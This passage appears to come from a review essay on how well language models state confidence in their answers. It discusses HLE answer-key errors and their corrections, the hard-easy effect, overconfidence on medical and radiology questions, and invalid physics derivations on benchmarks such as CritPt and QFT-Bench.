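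The effect of such errors on a score is easy to write down. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for human graders who make mistakes, and it works equally well for answer keys. Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy, $s$ the chance that a right answer is marked right, and $\alpha$ the chance that a wrong answer is marked right. The measured accuracy is

$$r = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta)$$

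If 18% of the answer keys are wrong and wrong answers never match a wrong key, then $s = 0.82$ and $\alpha = 0$. A model that is right half the time scores 41%, so if it correctly stated 50% confidence on every question, it would look overconfident by 9 points. A model that is right 10% of the time scores less than 2 points below its true accuracy.

HLE's filter makes the real effect larger than this, because models are more likely to be right on questions with wrong answer keys than on the rest. But wrong keys can't lower a model's measured accuracy by more than their share of the questions. If 29% of all HLE keys were wrong and o1 had answered all of those questions correctly, its average confidence would still exceed its accuracy by 56 points, down from 85.

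### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to correct the exam. Outside experts, most with a master's degree or doctorate, checked the statement, answer and reference solution of all 2,500 questions and verified 668 without changes. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for faulty questions, and a third group chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed, lacked the necessary specialist knowledge or would have had to make unusual assumptions.

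In one biology question, the answer key gave the reticular formation as the site of the damage that causes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The right answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nuclei. The reference solution to a physics question about excitons (bound pairs of an electron and a hole) mixed up three different energies and gave a negative Rydberg energy, which makes no physical sense. The corrected value is 0.5 electronvolts.

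The figure of 1,143 overstates how many questions were marked wrongly, since some revisions changed only the reference solution, which graders don't use. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the questions with a new statement or answer and by 10 points on the whole exam, so those questions make up about 26% of the exam. The scores of four other models give the same share, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. These tests used only HLE's text questions, so 26% is about 560 questions.

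The table shows each model's results before and after the corrections. "Revised questions" are those with a new statement or answer.

| Model | Accuracy, full set | RMS error, full set | Accuracy, revised questions | RMS error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% |
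| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55% → 46% | 14% → 48% | 70% → 39% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 66% → 57% | 14% → 48% | 79% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56% → 46% | 8% → 47% | 70% → 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73% → 63% | 8% → 43% | 83% → 47% |

In every row, the calibration error falls by about as much as accuracy rises. We would expect this if the models stated about the same confidence as before but had more of their answers marked right.

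Zhai and colleagues also compared each model's confidence on the original and repaired versions of questions whose statements were faulty. Average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the repair, depending on the model, but hardly changed over the full set. They suggest that low confidence could help to flag faulty questions, but a shift this small would be a weak signal for any single question.

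The small rise also means that models were nearly as sure of their answers to faulty questions as to sound ones. Their confidence may have been justified if only the answer key was wrong. But no answer deserved high confidence if the question was ambiguous or lacked a necessary condition, so a model that was highly confident in those cases was overconfident, even though the test was also flawed. Some models are similarly overconfident on questions that researchers have deliberately made impossible.

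How often this happened depends on the kind of fault. Errors of notation or formatting made up 95% of the faults in question statements in computer science and 57% in chemistry. A capable model can often work out what the writer meant despite such errors, and when it can, it has no reason to be less confident. In physics, by contrast, 57% of the faults were ambiguities or contradictions.

### Did model answers shape the corrections?

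In the first stage of the audit, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and a question that they all kept failing could go back to the experts. In the second, models proposed their own repairs and checked the finished ones. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts. But this procedure draws attention to a wrong answer key only when the models disagree with it. An expert who is unsure may also lean towards an answer that several models give.

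The scores are consistent with some bias of this kind. All seven models did better on the revised questions than on those that kept their original statement and answer, where accuracy can be estimated from the table and the 26% share. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did only about 1 point better (49% against 48%), but Grok 4.1 Fast did about 19 points better (43% against 24%). The weaker models nearly caught up with the stronger ones on the revised questions, as they would if the new answer keys tended to match the answer most models give.

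There are innocent explanations too. A question with a wrong answer key could pass HLE's filter without being hard, so the revised questions may be easier. The unrevised group also includes the 689 uncertain questions, and any wrong keys among them would lower that group's scores. To tell these explanations apart, experts who hadn't seen any model's answers would need to repair a set of questions.

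Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its competitors. Some gains differ between the paper's text and its table by up to about a point, which is too little to matter here.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The exam's organisers have also been correcting it through HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that they update with community feedback. The September 17, 2026 release followed a year of internal checks and reviews by outside experts. Phan and colleagues intend HLE-Rolling to replace the original once models reach its "noise ceiling", the score beyond which most of the remaining misses come from bad questions. If 18% of the answer keys were wrong, that ceiling would be around 82%.

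The same release replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. If the easy questions were those that current models answer correctly, the update reduces one source of apparent overconfidence and increases the other.

Half of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis still prompts models for a confidence score with every answer but scores only accuracy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A calibration error on these questions would be a much better guide to current models than the figures on the original HLE. It would need some care to interpret, because 272 of the questions include an image, and models that can't take images receive only the text but are graded on all 1,000.

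Newer tests select questions by model performance as well. The second version of CritPt has 70 physics problems, and Artificial Analysis uses a "hard subset" of 40, which leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Suppose a model solves 45 of the 70, including those 30, and states 64% confidence in each answer. It is calibrated on the full set, but on the hard subset it solves 15 of 40, or 38%, and looks overconfident by about 26 points.

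### How much overconfidence survives

For the seven models in *HLE-Verified*, correcting the exam removed between 12% and 20% of the calibration error. GPT-5.2's error fell from 45% to 36%. Its true error may be lower, since the 689 uncertain questions are still in the set with their original answer keys. If all of them were faulty, and repairing them raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as much as repairing the others did, its error would fall by about another 10 points, to roughly 25%. If model answers influenced the new keys, the true error is higher than these figures suggest.

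The size of the selection effect is harder to estimate. For o1, selection and wrong answer keys together do not fully explain the measured overconfidence. Even if o1 was right on a further 26% of HLE, a calibrated model would have needed at least 80,000 submissions to make the remaining errors at o1's level of confidence. That is not far above the 70,000 that contributors sent in, but the 80,000 figure relies at every step on the assumption most favourable to this explanation.

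The same count is inconclusive for GPT-5.2. It gets 57% of the corrected exam wrong, which would be about 7,400 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, and its average confidence can't be much above 79%. A calibrated model with 79% confidence could make that many errors on about 35,000 questions, half the number submitted. So GPT-5.2 could be well calibrated on the kind of question contributors submitted and still show a calibration error of 36% on the ones the organisers kept.

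## Whether overconfidence grows with difficulty and with stakes

A model can be well calibrated on questions in general and still be overconfident on the hardest ones. This leads to a common worry: that models are worst calibrated exactly where a scientific error costs most. The worry rests on three premises:

1. Overconfidence rises with difficulty.
2. Research questions are the difficult ones.
3. The costliest errors fall on research questions.

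Overconfidence usually rises with how difficult a question is for the model. Difficulty for people and high stakes are weaker grounds for expecting it, because questions that are hard for people can be easy for a model, and some of the most dangerous questions are easy for both.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance.

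Five of the six question sets already existed, and the researchers wrote the sixth, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Each LifeEval question gives an American's sex and an age that the person has reached. The model estimates the person's age at death and states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability, so the researchers could compare it with the stated one.

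Across all the sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The table shows how this gap, averaged over the 11 models, varied.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeEval, within 1 year | 34% | 10% | +25 |
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval, within 20 years | 81% | 92% | −12 |
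| Reading questions from a college entrance test | 82% | 94% | −12 |

Models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as questions got harder. Michael and colleagues measured this on LifeEval as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. Most models' age estimates were close to the best possible, so a slope of 0 means confidence fell as fast as the real chance of success, and a slope of 1 means it didn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%. The average slope was 0.73 for the six models without extended reasoning and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

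Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of using actual values from the tables in 71% of their responses. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another reasoning model, showed such signs in only one of 751 responses and still had a slope of 0.18, so memorization isn't the whole explanation.

### Why the effect is so common

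Some hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. Sort questions into groups by difficulty, let $a$ be the accuracy in a group and $c$ the average confidence, and fit a straight line through the groups:

$$c = \alpha + \beta a$$

Overconfidence is then

$$c - a = \alpha - (1-\beta)\,a$$

Overconfidence falls as accuracy rises if $\beta$, the slope of a line fitted to confidence against accuracy, is below 1. This slope is $\beta = r\,s_c/s_a$, where $r$ is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are their standard deviations across the groups. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, $\beta$ is below 1 whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. If the two vary equally, any noise in the confidence still brings $r$, and therefore $\beta$, below 1.

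The line through the hardest and easiest LifeEval questions has a slope $\beta$ of $(80.5-34.2)/(92.0-9.6)$, or about 0.56, and an intercept $\alpha$ of about 29%. It predicts overconfidence when accuracy is below about 66% and underconfidence when accuracy is above that.

Overconfidence can grow with difficulty even if a model has no general tendency to exaggerate. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question but answers 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half correctly. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but it is underconfident by 20 points on the easy half and overconfident by 20 on the hard half, because its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. A researcher who asks only hard questions would therefore get answers that are overconfident by 20 points on average.

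LifeEval probably understates the problem for science. Its questions state the margin of error, which makes it clear that getting the right year is harder than getting the right two decades, whereas nothing in a physics problem indicates that the standard method fails. The LifeEval line predicts 33% confidence at 8% accuracy, but o1's stated confidence was 93% at that accuracy on HLE.

### Expert-level science

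Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared high school, college and expert questions in the same subjects, taking the expert questions from GPQA. In chemistry, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% to 35%, while its expected calibration error rose from 12.5% to 31% to 48.5%. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 92%, 90% and 84%, so it fell by about 8 points while accuracy fell by 44. People in an earlier psychology experiment adjusted their estimates to difficulty more than the models did.

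GPT-4o had some ability to recognise the hard questions. When Xu and colleagues had it answer ten expert chemistry questions and then estimate how many it had got right, the calibration error was 31%. When they asked only how many of the ten it could answer, and collected the answers separately, the error was 16% and accuracy was almost the same. Producing an answer seems to have raised the model's confidence in it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

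The pattern persists in some newer models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on GPQA Diamond and a sample of HLE. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence fell from 94% on GPQA to 89% on HLE, while its calibration error rose from 6% to 51%. GPT-5 mini's confidence fell more, from 86% to 69%, but its error still rose from 9% to 57%. HLE's filter and faulty answer keys inflate the error there, so difficulty accounts for only part of the increase.

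### EDB-Bio and underconfidence about hypotheses

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* that leading models were systematically underconfident on a difficult biological task, which seems to be evidence against overconfidence growing with difficulty. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, gives a model a hypothesis, such as "drug D increases the activity of gene G in cancer cell line C", and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model states the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the researchers score that probability against the withheld result of a real experiment. The hypotheses cover drug effects on gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

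Half of the hypotheses are true by design, so a forecaster who always states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not do significantly better than that. Yet they ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. Their probabilities were miscalibrated, mostly because they were too low.

"Underconfident" here means that the models rated hypotheses as less likely to be true than they were, not that they doubted their own answers. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability to each hypothesis in a group of which 40% are true. It is underconfident by the benchmark's measure. But if asked for a yes or no, it would answer "no" with 80% confidence and be right 60% of the time, which is overconfidence of 20 points. A model that rates hypotheses too low is underconfident in both senses only if it gives them a probability above 50%, for example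 60% when 75% are true.

The balance of true and false hypotheses also matters. The source data were not balanced, and a biologist who knows that most drugs don't affect most genes would also start from a low probability. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to assume a starting probability of 50%, calibration improved modestly, but the models ranked the hypotheses less accurately.

Every model in the study also showed a kind of overconfidence, changing its probability in response to new evidence by more than the outcomes justified. The open model Qwen3 without reasoning was the worst, with changes about eight times too large. Training Qwen3 with proper scoring rules greatly improved its probabilities, and the best trained version had a Brier score of 0.177.

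EDB-Bio is therefore compatible with the hard-easy effect, but it shows that whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on what the researcher asks it to assign a probability to. When a scientist uses a model to screen hypotheses, the model may do more harm by underrating good ones than by overrating bad ones.

### Hard for people, easy for models

The hard-easy effect depends on how often a particular model is right, and how hard people find a question is a poor guide to that. On the law school logic puzzles, four of the 11 models in the study by Michael and colleagues got at least 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%, so no model scored near the 59% average in the table above. o3, one of those four, was underconfident by 15 points, while GPT-4o was overconfident by 50.

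The same is now true of some research-level questions. GPT-4o was badly overconfident on the chemistry questions in GPQA, an expert-level test, but two years later Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 6% on the Diamond subset. Leading models also solve many of CritPt's physics problems on every attempt. A given research question isn't necessarily difficult for the model answering it, even if research questions are difficult on average.

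This makes the premise hard to apply. A researcher would need to know which questions are hard for the model, and the model's stated confidence should indicate this, but that confidence may be unreliable. Where similar questions with known answers exist, the model's accuracy on them is a better guide.

### Errors that could hurt someone

Difficulty and stakes are separate properties of a question. Whether sodium azide can safely be used with the solvent dichloromethane is a textbook question, but a wrong answer can cause an explosion. A wrong step in a derivation about an exotic phase of matter may waste a month of a student's time without hurting anyone.

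Much of the evidence on confidence in dangerous answers comes from medicine. On ordinary medical exam questions, recent models are fairly well calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 answered 89% and 91% of the questions correctly, and both had calibration errors of about 6%. Average calibration error by specialty ranged from 4% for skin conditions, where accuracy was highest, to 14% for social and preventive medicine, where it was lowest. This looks like the hard-easy effect again, but the researchers didn't control for difficulty, and they suspect that the correct answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous.

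To find out whether confidence changes when an error is dangerous, researchers have to separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist marked each answer option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. The researchers then tested 34 models with downloadable weights and measured confidence by how often a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly.

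Without any reference material, the models were wrong 26.5% of the time, and nearly half of those errors were high-risk. On a confidence scale where 100 means the same choice every time, the models averaged 94.9 for right answers, 86.8 for all wrong answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. About two thirds of the high-risk errors had a confidence of 80 or more. Since confidence was about the same for high-risk errors as for errors overall, these figures don't show that higher stakes make the models either more overconfident or more cautious.

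The dangerous errors were also concentrated in certain questions. On the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk option. A user who got a dangerous answer to one of these questions and checked it with a second model would often have received another dangerous answer.

Stated confidence can be just as unhelpful. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three older models answer simulated patients' questions about their scan reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The models rated most of the 131 answers with clinically significant misinformation 8 or higher: 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94% for GPT-4o mini and all of them for Grok 4. Without the same figures for correct answers, we can't tell whether the models were less sure when they were wrong. The patients' questions, such as where in the body a finding is,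 were also not research questions, and a patient would have had little means of spotting a mistake.

The main problem with the third premise is that errors with serious consequences occur on routine questions as well as research questions, and models may be right most of the time on the routine ones.

### Telling the model what an error costs

A model could in principle compensate for high stakes by declining to answer more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by stating the stakes in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if $c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0$, which means

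$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 it should be at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100 at least 99%.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, GPT-5 mini's decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling it to use its confidence when deciding made little difference. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), an earlier framework that also told models the level of risk, found similar weaknesses. By contrast, the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined to answer despite high stated confidence.

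Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. This improved all ten models' scores on HLE at high penalties, but every score remained below zero, the score for declining every question. The threshold works only if the stated confidence is accurate, and the models' confidence on hard questions was far too high.

General warnings have little effect either. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) added notes to 500 medical questions. The strongest note warned that the information might be insufficient and asked for a cautious answer, and GPT-5's average confidence went from 81% to 80%. The small change is reasonable, because the questions hadn't changed and GPT-5 was getting 83% of them right. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine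 the correct answer", GPT-5's confidence fell to 69%, but the model chose the new option only 19% of the time.

### A simple cost model

The expected cost of relying on an answer is the chance that it is wrong ($e$), times the chance that nobody notices in time ($u$), times the harm if nobody does ($H$):

$$\text{expected cost} = e \times u \times H$$

Suppose a model gets questions like the one about sodium azide wrong 2% of the time, half of those errors go unnoticed, and each unnoticed error causes an accident costing \$200,000. The expected cost is $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 200{,}000$, or \$2,000 per question. Now suppose it gets a kind of research derivation wrong half the time, 40% of those errors go unnoticed, and each unnoticed error wastes \$5,000 of work. The expected cost is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 5{,}000$, or \$1,000 per derivation. The model is 25 times as likely to get the derivation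 wrong, but the safety question has twice the expected cost. These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the order. A flawed derivation could cost far more than an accident if a laboratory built an expensive instrument based on it.

Overconfidence matters because it affects whether a researcher has an answer checked. If an expert can check a derivation for \$500 and will always find an error, the check is worthwhile when skipping it has an expected cost above \$500. At a stated confidence of 95%, with a 40% chance that an error goes unnoticed without the check and a \$5,000 cost if it does, that expected cost is $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 5{,}000$, or \$100, so the check does not seem worth buying. But if the model is actually wrong half the time, the check would save \$500 on average. If an unnoticed error would instead cost \$50,000, the expected cost would be \$1,000 even at the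 stated confidence, so the researcher would pay for the check anyway and the overconfidence would do no damage.

With these numbers, the false 95% leads to the wrong decision only when the harm is between \$2,500 and \$25,000. Below that range a check isn't worth the money, and above it a check is worth the money even if the 95% is accurate. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage near the top of the range, where an error is expensive but a careful person who trusts the 95% would still skip the check. In practice people don't always check when they should, so the damage can extend well above that range.

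Even if the model is perfectly calibrated and states 98% confidence, the safety question is worth a \$500 check, because the 2% chance of error has an expected cost of \$2,000.

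## Physics derivations that look right and are wrong

Answering a problem in theoretical physics usually takes a long derivation, and one bad step can make the answer wrong. An invalid derivation is one that reads as competent physics but has at least one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, give a simple example from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The problem concerned Feynman diagrams, the drawings of lines and vertices that physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. In this theory, every vertex has one end of a "vector" line. A line between two vertices uses up two such ends, and a line that leaves the diagram uses up one. With $V$ vertices, $I$ internal lines and $E$ external ones, the ends must add up to

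$$2I + E = V$$

The model mistakenly wrote $I + E = V$, although it counted both ends of the internal electron lines correctly. The rest of its algebra was consistent and led to a general formula for how badly the diagram's integral diverges. In four dimensions, the divergence in that formula grows three times as fast with the number of vertices as it should.

An arithmetic slip, such as writing 7 × 8 = 54, also makes the answer wrong, but the method is still valid and anyone who redoes the calculation will find the mistake. If a step in the derivation is invalid, redoing the arithmetic only reproduces the wrong answer. A model can also reach the right answer through a derivation that doesn't support it. This isn't a confident error, because the answer is right, but readers have little reason to trust the next answer the model derives the same way.

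A long derivation has many steps that could be invalid. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and never catches its own mistakes. It then completes a 50-step derivation without error about 60% of the time and a 200-step derivation about 13% of the time.

### How CritPt works

CritPt tests whether models can get through such derivations on problems they haven't seen. Physicists wrote its 71 challenges for Zhu and colleagues, drawing on their own research. Some challenges change the conditions of a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and some ask for an intermediate calculation that a paper left out. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. The benchmark also has 190 smaller steps, called checkpoints, which include special cases and simpler versions of the full problems.

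Many physics results come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system, so a model could guess them. The contributors therefore asked for quantities with less predictable values, such as long decimals, large whole numbers or complicated formulas. The model writes out a full solution, then copies its answer into a code template. A program checks numbers against a tolerance set by the expert, formulas with algebra software, and Python functions on test cases. Every part of a multi-part answer must be right. Zhu and colleagues published the solution to one challenge as an example and keep the other 70 private.

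Because the answers are so hard to guess, a right one is good evidence that the derivation was sound. A failure reveals much less, because models taking CritPt aren't asked to state their confidence and a missing answer scores the same as a wrong one. In Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), the AI company's report on its own physics system, the open model Kimi K2.6 ran out of space on 56 of the 70 problems before it could answer. It answered the other 14 and got four right, for a score of 5.7%. At most 10 of its 66 failures could therefore have been confident errors.

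### Scores and consistency

In the first version of their paper, in 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved 4.0% of the challenges without tools. The latest version, from May 2026, gives 5.7%, and no other model in it scored above 2% without tools. Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder reported 9.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in an early independent run, and according to Hugging Face, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 30.6% by May 2026. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 35.7%.

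Those figures are for the original problems. For version 2, the CritPt team and other physicists corrected underspecified statements, errors and typos in some of them. Artificial Analysis also lets models run code on version 2, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Seven leading models solved the same 30 of the 70 problems on all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43% on the full set.

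This is a large change from 2025. Zhu and colleagues counted a challenge as consistently solved if a model got it right in at least four of five runs. By that looser standard, GPT-5 without tools solved three of the 70 challenges, and no other model they tested solved any.

The averages and consistency figures together show how scattered the right answers were. GPT-5 gave about 20 right answers in 350 attempts, and between 12 and 15 of them came from the three challenges it solved consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about seven. It never solved a challenge more than three times out of five, so those seven came from at least three challenges, and it failed at least twice on each. A physicist who saw Gemini answer a problem correctly would have had little reason to expect another right answer on the same problem.

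Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models fail on later checkpoints because they build on earlier mistakes. GPT-5 got 15.3% of the checkpoints right when it worked only from its own previous answers, and 20.0% when the researchers gave it the expert's answer to each checkpoint before it tried the next. Inherited mistakes therefore explain only a small part of its failures.

### A worked example

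The published challenge is about error detection in quantum computers. Operations (gates) on qubits, the units of quantum information, sometimes go wrong. An error-detecting code spreads the information in two "logical" qubits over four physical ones, so that checks reveal many errors and the user can discard the affected runs. The logical fidelity $F$ is the probability that the state is right, given that it passed every check. The challenge asks for $F$ as a function of $p$, the probability that a given two-qubit gate goes wrong.

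The circuit has five of these gates. Each can work properly or fail in one of 15 ways, which makes $16^5$, or about a million, combinations. The right answer is a ratio of two polynomials with terms up to $p^5$. For small $p$ it is close to

$$F \approx 1 - \tfrac{16}{25}\,p^2$$

Hugging Face gave this problem to Gemini 3 Flash 40 times. The model was right twice. In most of the other runs it answered $F(p) = 1$, meaning that the protected state is always perfect. Its argument had two steps:

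1. The checks catch the errors that a single faulty gate can cause.
2. Therefore any state that passes the checks is right.

Step 1 is essentially sound. A single faulty gate can't corrupt the state without a check detecting it, so the correct answer has no term proportional to $p$. Step 2 doesn't follow, because two gates can fail in the same run and their errors can hide each other from the checks.

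The challenge's second checkpoint has the same structure but only two gates, so the correct derivation is short. Each gate prepares an entangled pair of qubits. Three of the gate's 15 possible errors leave the pair unchanged. The other 12 lead to three wrong states, four errors to each, so each wrong state has probability $4p/15$. A pair is correct with probability $1 - 4p/5$. The code's checks pass exactly when both pairs are in the same state.

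If one pair is wrong and the other is right, the checks fail and the user discards the run. If both pairs are wrong in the same way, the checks pass and the result is bad. There are three ways for this to happen, with a total probability of $3(4p/15)^2 = 16p^2/75$. Both pairs are right with probability $(1-4p/5)^2$. The fidelity is therefore

$$F = \frac{(1-\frac{4}{5}p)^2}{(1-\frac{4}{5}p)^2 + \frac{16}{75}p^2} = 1 - \frac{16p^2}{75 - 120p + 64p^2}$$

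which is equivalent to the published answer. The argument from single errors would give $F = 1$ here too, because it leaves out the term $16p^2/75$.

An expert might well be suspicious of a perfect result from noisy equipment, but the usual quick checks don't expose the error. In the full challenge, the correct fidelity at an error rate of 1% is 99.993%, so the wrong answer, $F(p) = 1$, is off by less than one part in 10,000. The table compares the right answer with this one and a more complicated wrong formula from another run.

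| Check | Right answer | $F(p) = 1$ | Complicated wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise ($p = 0$) should give 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| There should be no term proportional to $p$ | None | None | Has one |
| If every gate fails ($p = 1$), the result should be about 1/4 | 0.25 | 1 | 21 |

The complicated formula fails immediately because it gives a probability of 25, and a probability can't exceed 1. The simple formula passes the first two checks and fails only the third, which a reader interested in realistic error rates might not try.

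Asking the model again wouldn't have helped much either. In the study by Müller and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers was the best measure of confidence, but here most runs gave the same wrong answer. Hugging Face also tried a method that generates several solutions and repeatedly combines them, which raised the success rate from 5% to 35%. When most of the initial solutions contained the same mistake, the method combined them without finding it.

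For Zhu and colleagues, an expert read other models' solutions to the same challenge. On the second checkpoint, nearly all the models got the general method right, but most couldn't carry it out. OpenAI's o3 had solved the first checkpoint five times out of five, with some of the clearest solutions, but it solved the second only twice. When the best models were wrong, their solutions were often tidy and plausible, with the mistake hidden in the algebra or in an assumption, and the expert called them "a bit dangerous to use". Models that always failed were safer in this respect, because their reasoning was confused and their answers changed from run to run.

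On the full circuit, every model without code execution failed, and the expert thought a researcher would easily notice the errors. Yet none of these models indicated that it couldn't solve the problem, and they gave long justifications for made-up numbers. These errors were also confident, but they would have misled fewer specialists than the tidy solutions to the easier checkpoint.

### How the steps fail

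Models often use a result outside the conditions under which it holds. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), a set of problems from undergraduate to research level, includes one that asks for an approximation to an integral for any upper limit $b$ between 0 and 1. One of OpenAI's o-series models derived an approximation that holds only when $b$ is much smaller than 1. It then substituted this into an equation where $b$ didn't have to be small, even though it seemed to have recognised the restriction earlier.

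A derivation can look right even when it uses an approximation outside the range where it holds, because the same approximation is correct within that range. For example, $1 - x$ approximates $e^{-x}$ well at $x = 0.1$, giving 0.90 instead of 0.905, but at $x = 1$ it gives 0 instead of 0.37. The TPBench paper reports that by early 2025, reasoning models such as o3-mini had mostly stopped making simple mistakes on undergraduate problems.

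Liu and colleagues sorted the errors of much newer models. They tested 39 models on QFT-Bench, their set of 75 quantum field theory problems ranging from hard graduate exercises to easy research problems. Twelve models got more than 95% right, missing at most three problems each. Weaker models mostly made conceptual errors, like the miscounted lines in the Feynman diagram. When stronger models failed, they usually had the physics right but made mistakes in carrying it out, answered a slightly different question, or replaced their result with a more familiar one.

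GPT-5.6 Terra made an error that Liu and colleagues classify as a calculation error. It read the mass of the Higgs particle off an equation without first putting the field into the standard form that this requires. This doubled the squared mass and made the final answer too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. By the definition used here, the error is an invalid step rather than a slip in arithmetic, because the rule the model used doesn't apply to the equation it had written.

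One problem asked for the conserved charge defined by a given transformation. Kimi K3 derived the right expression, then multiplied it by the coupling constant $e$ so that the first term would match the usual definition of electric charge. The given transformation had already fixed the scale, so the extra factor made the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues call this a strong-prior error. They found similar cases in which models flipped the sign of a result or used a well-known normalisation instead of the one in the question.

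It is hard to say how common each kind of error is, partly because researchers classify errors differently. The grading guide in *PhysMaster* (2025) counts an unjustified assumption as a conceptual error, along with using the wrong physical law. *PRL-Bench* (2026) counts an unjustified assumption as a derivation error, along with invented formulas, and has a separate category for wrong concepts. *PhysElite* (2026), which uses Olympiad-level problems, puts applying a law outside its valid conditions in the same category as choosing the wrong law. The same faulty solutions could therefore be classified as mostly conceptual errors under one scheme and mostly derivation errors under another.

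The schemes also differ in how finely they grade errors. PRL-Bench assigns one main error to each part of a problem, so it doesn't count a second invalid step in the same part. *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for applied mathematics, comes with a line-by-line grading guide that penalizes gaps according to how much they hide. Skipping basic algebra loses no points, but going from several complicated equations to a new one without showing the work loses 5 to 10 points out of 50. One explicit error, or a step made up to reach the desired result, reduces the score for logic to zero. This is harsh, but it suits derivations because the lines after an invalid step can't be relied on, even if each of them is correct.

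High scores on QFT-Bench are also a poor guide to how a model will do on less familiar problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 74 of the 75 problems, yet it scored 8.6% on CritPt without tools and usually failed the worked example above. A physicist who had tried it only on problems close to a graduate course would reasonably have trusted it and been badly misled.

### What the final answer leaves out

Marking only the final answer doesn't show whether the derivation supports it. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read the models' written reasoning and look for right answers that the reasoning didn't justify. On average across the 39 models, 7.2% of right answers were unjustified. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Meta's older Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are approximate because the judge was a language model and one of the models tested. They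 also exclude answers that showed too little working to assess.

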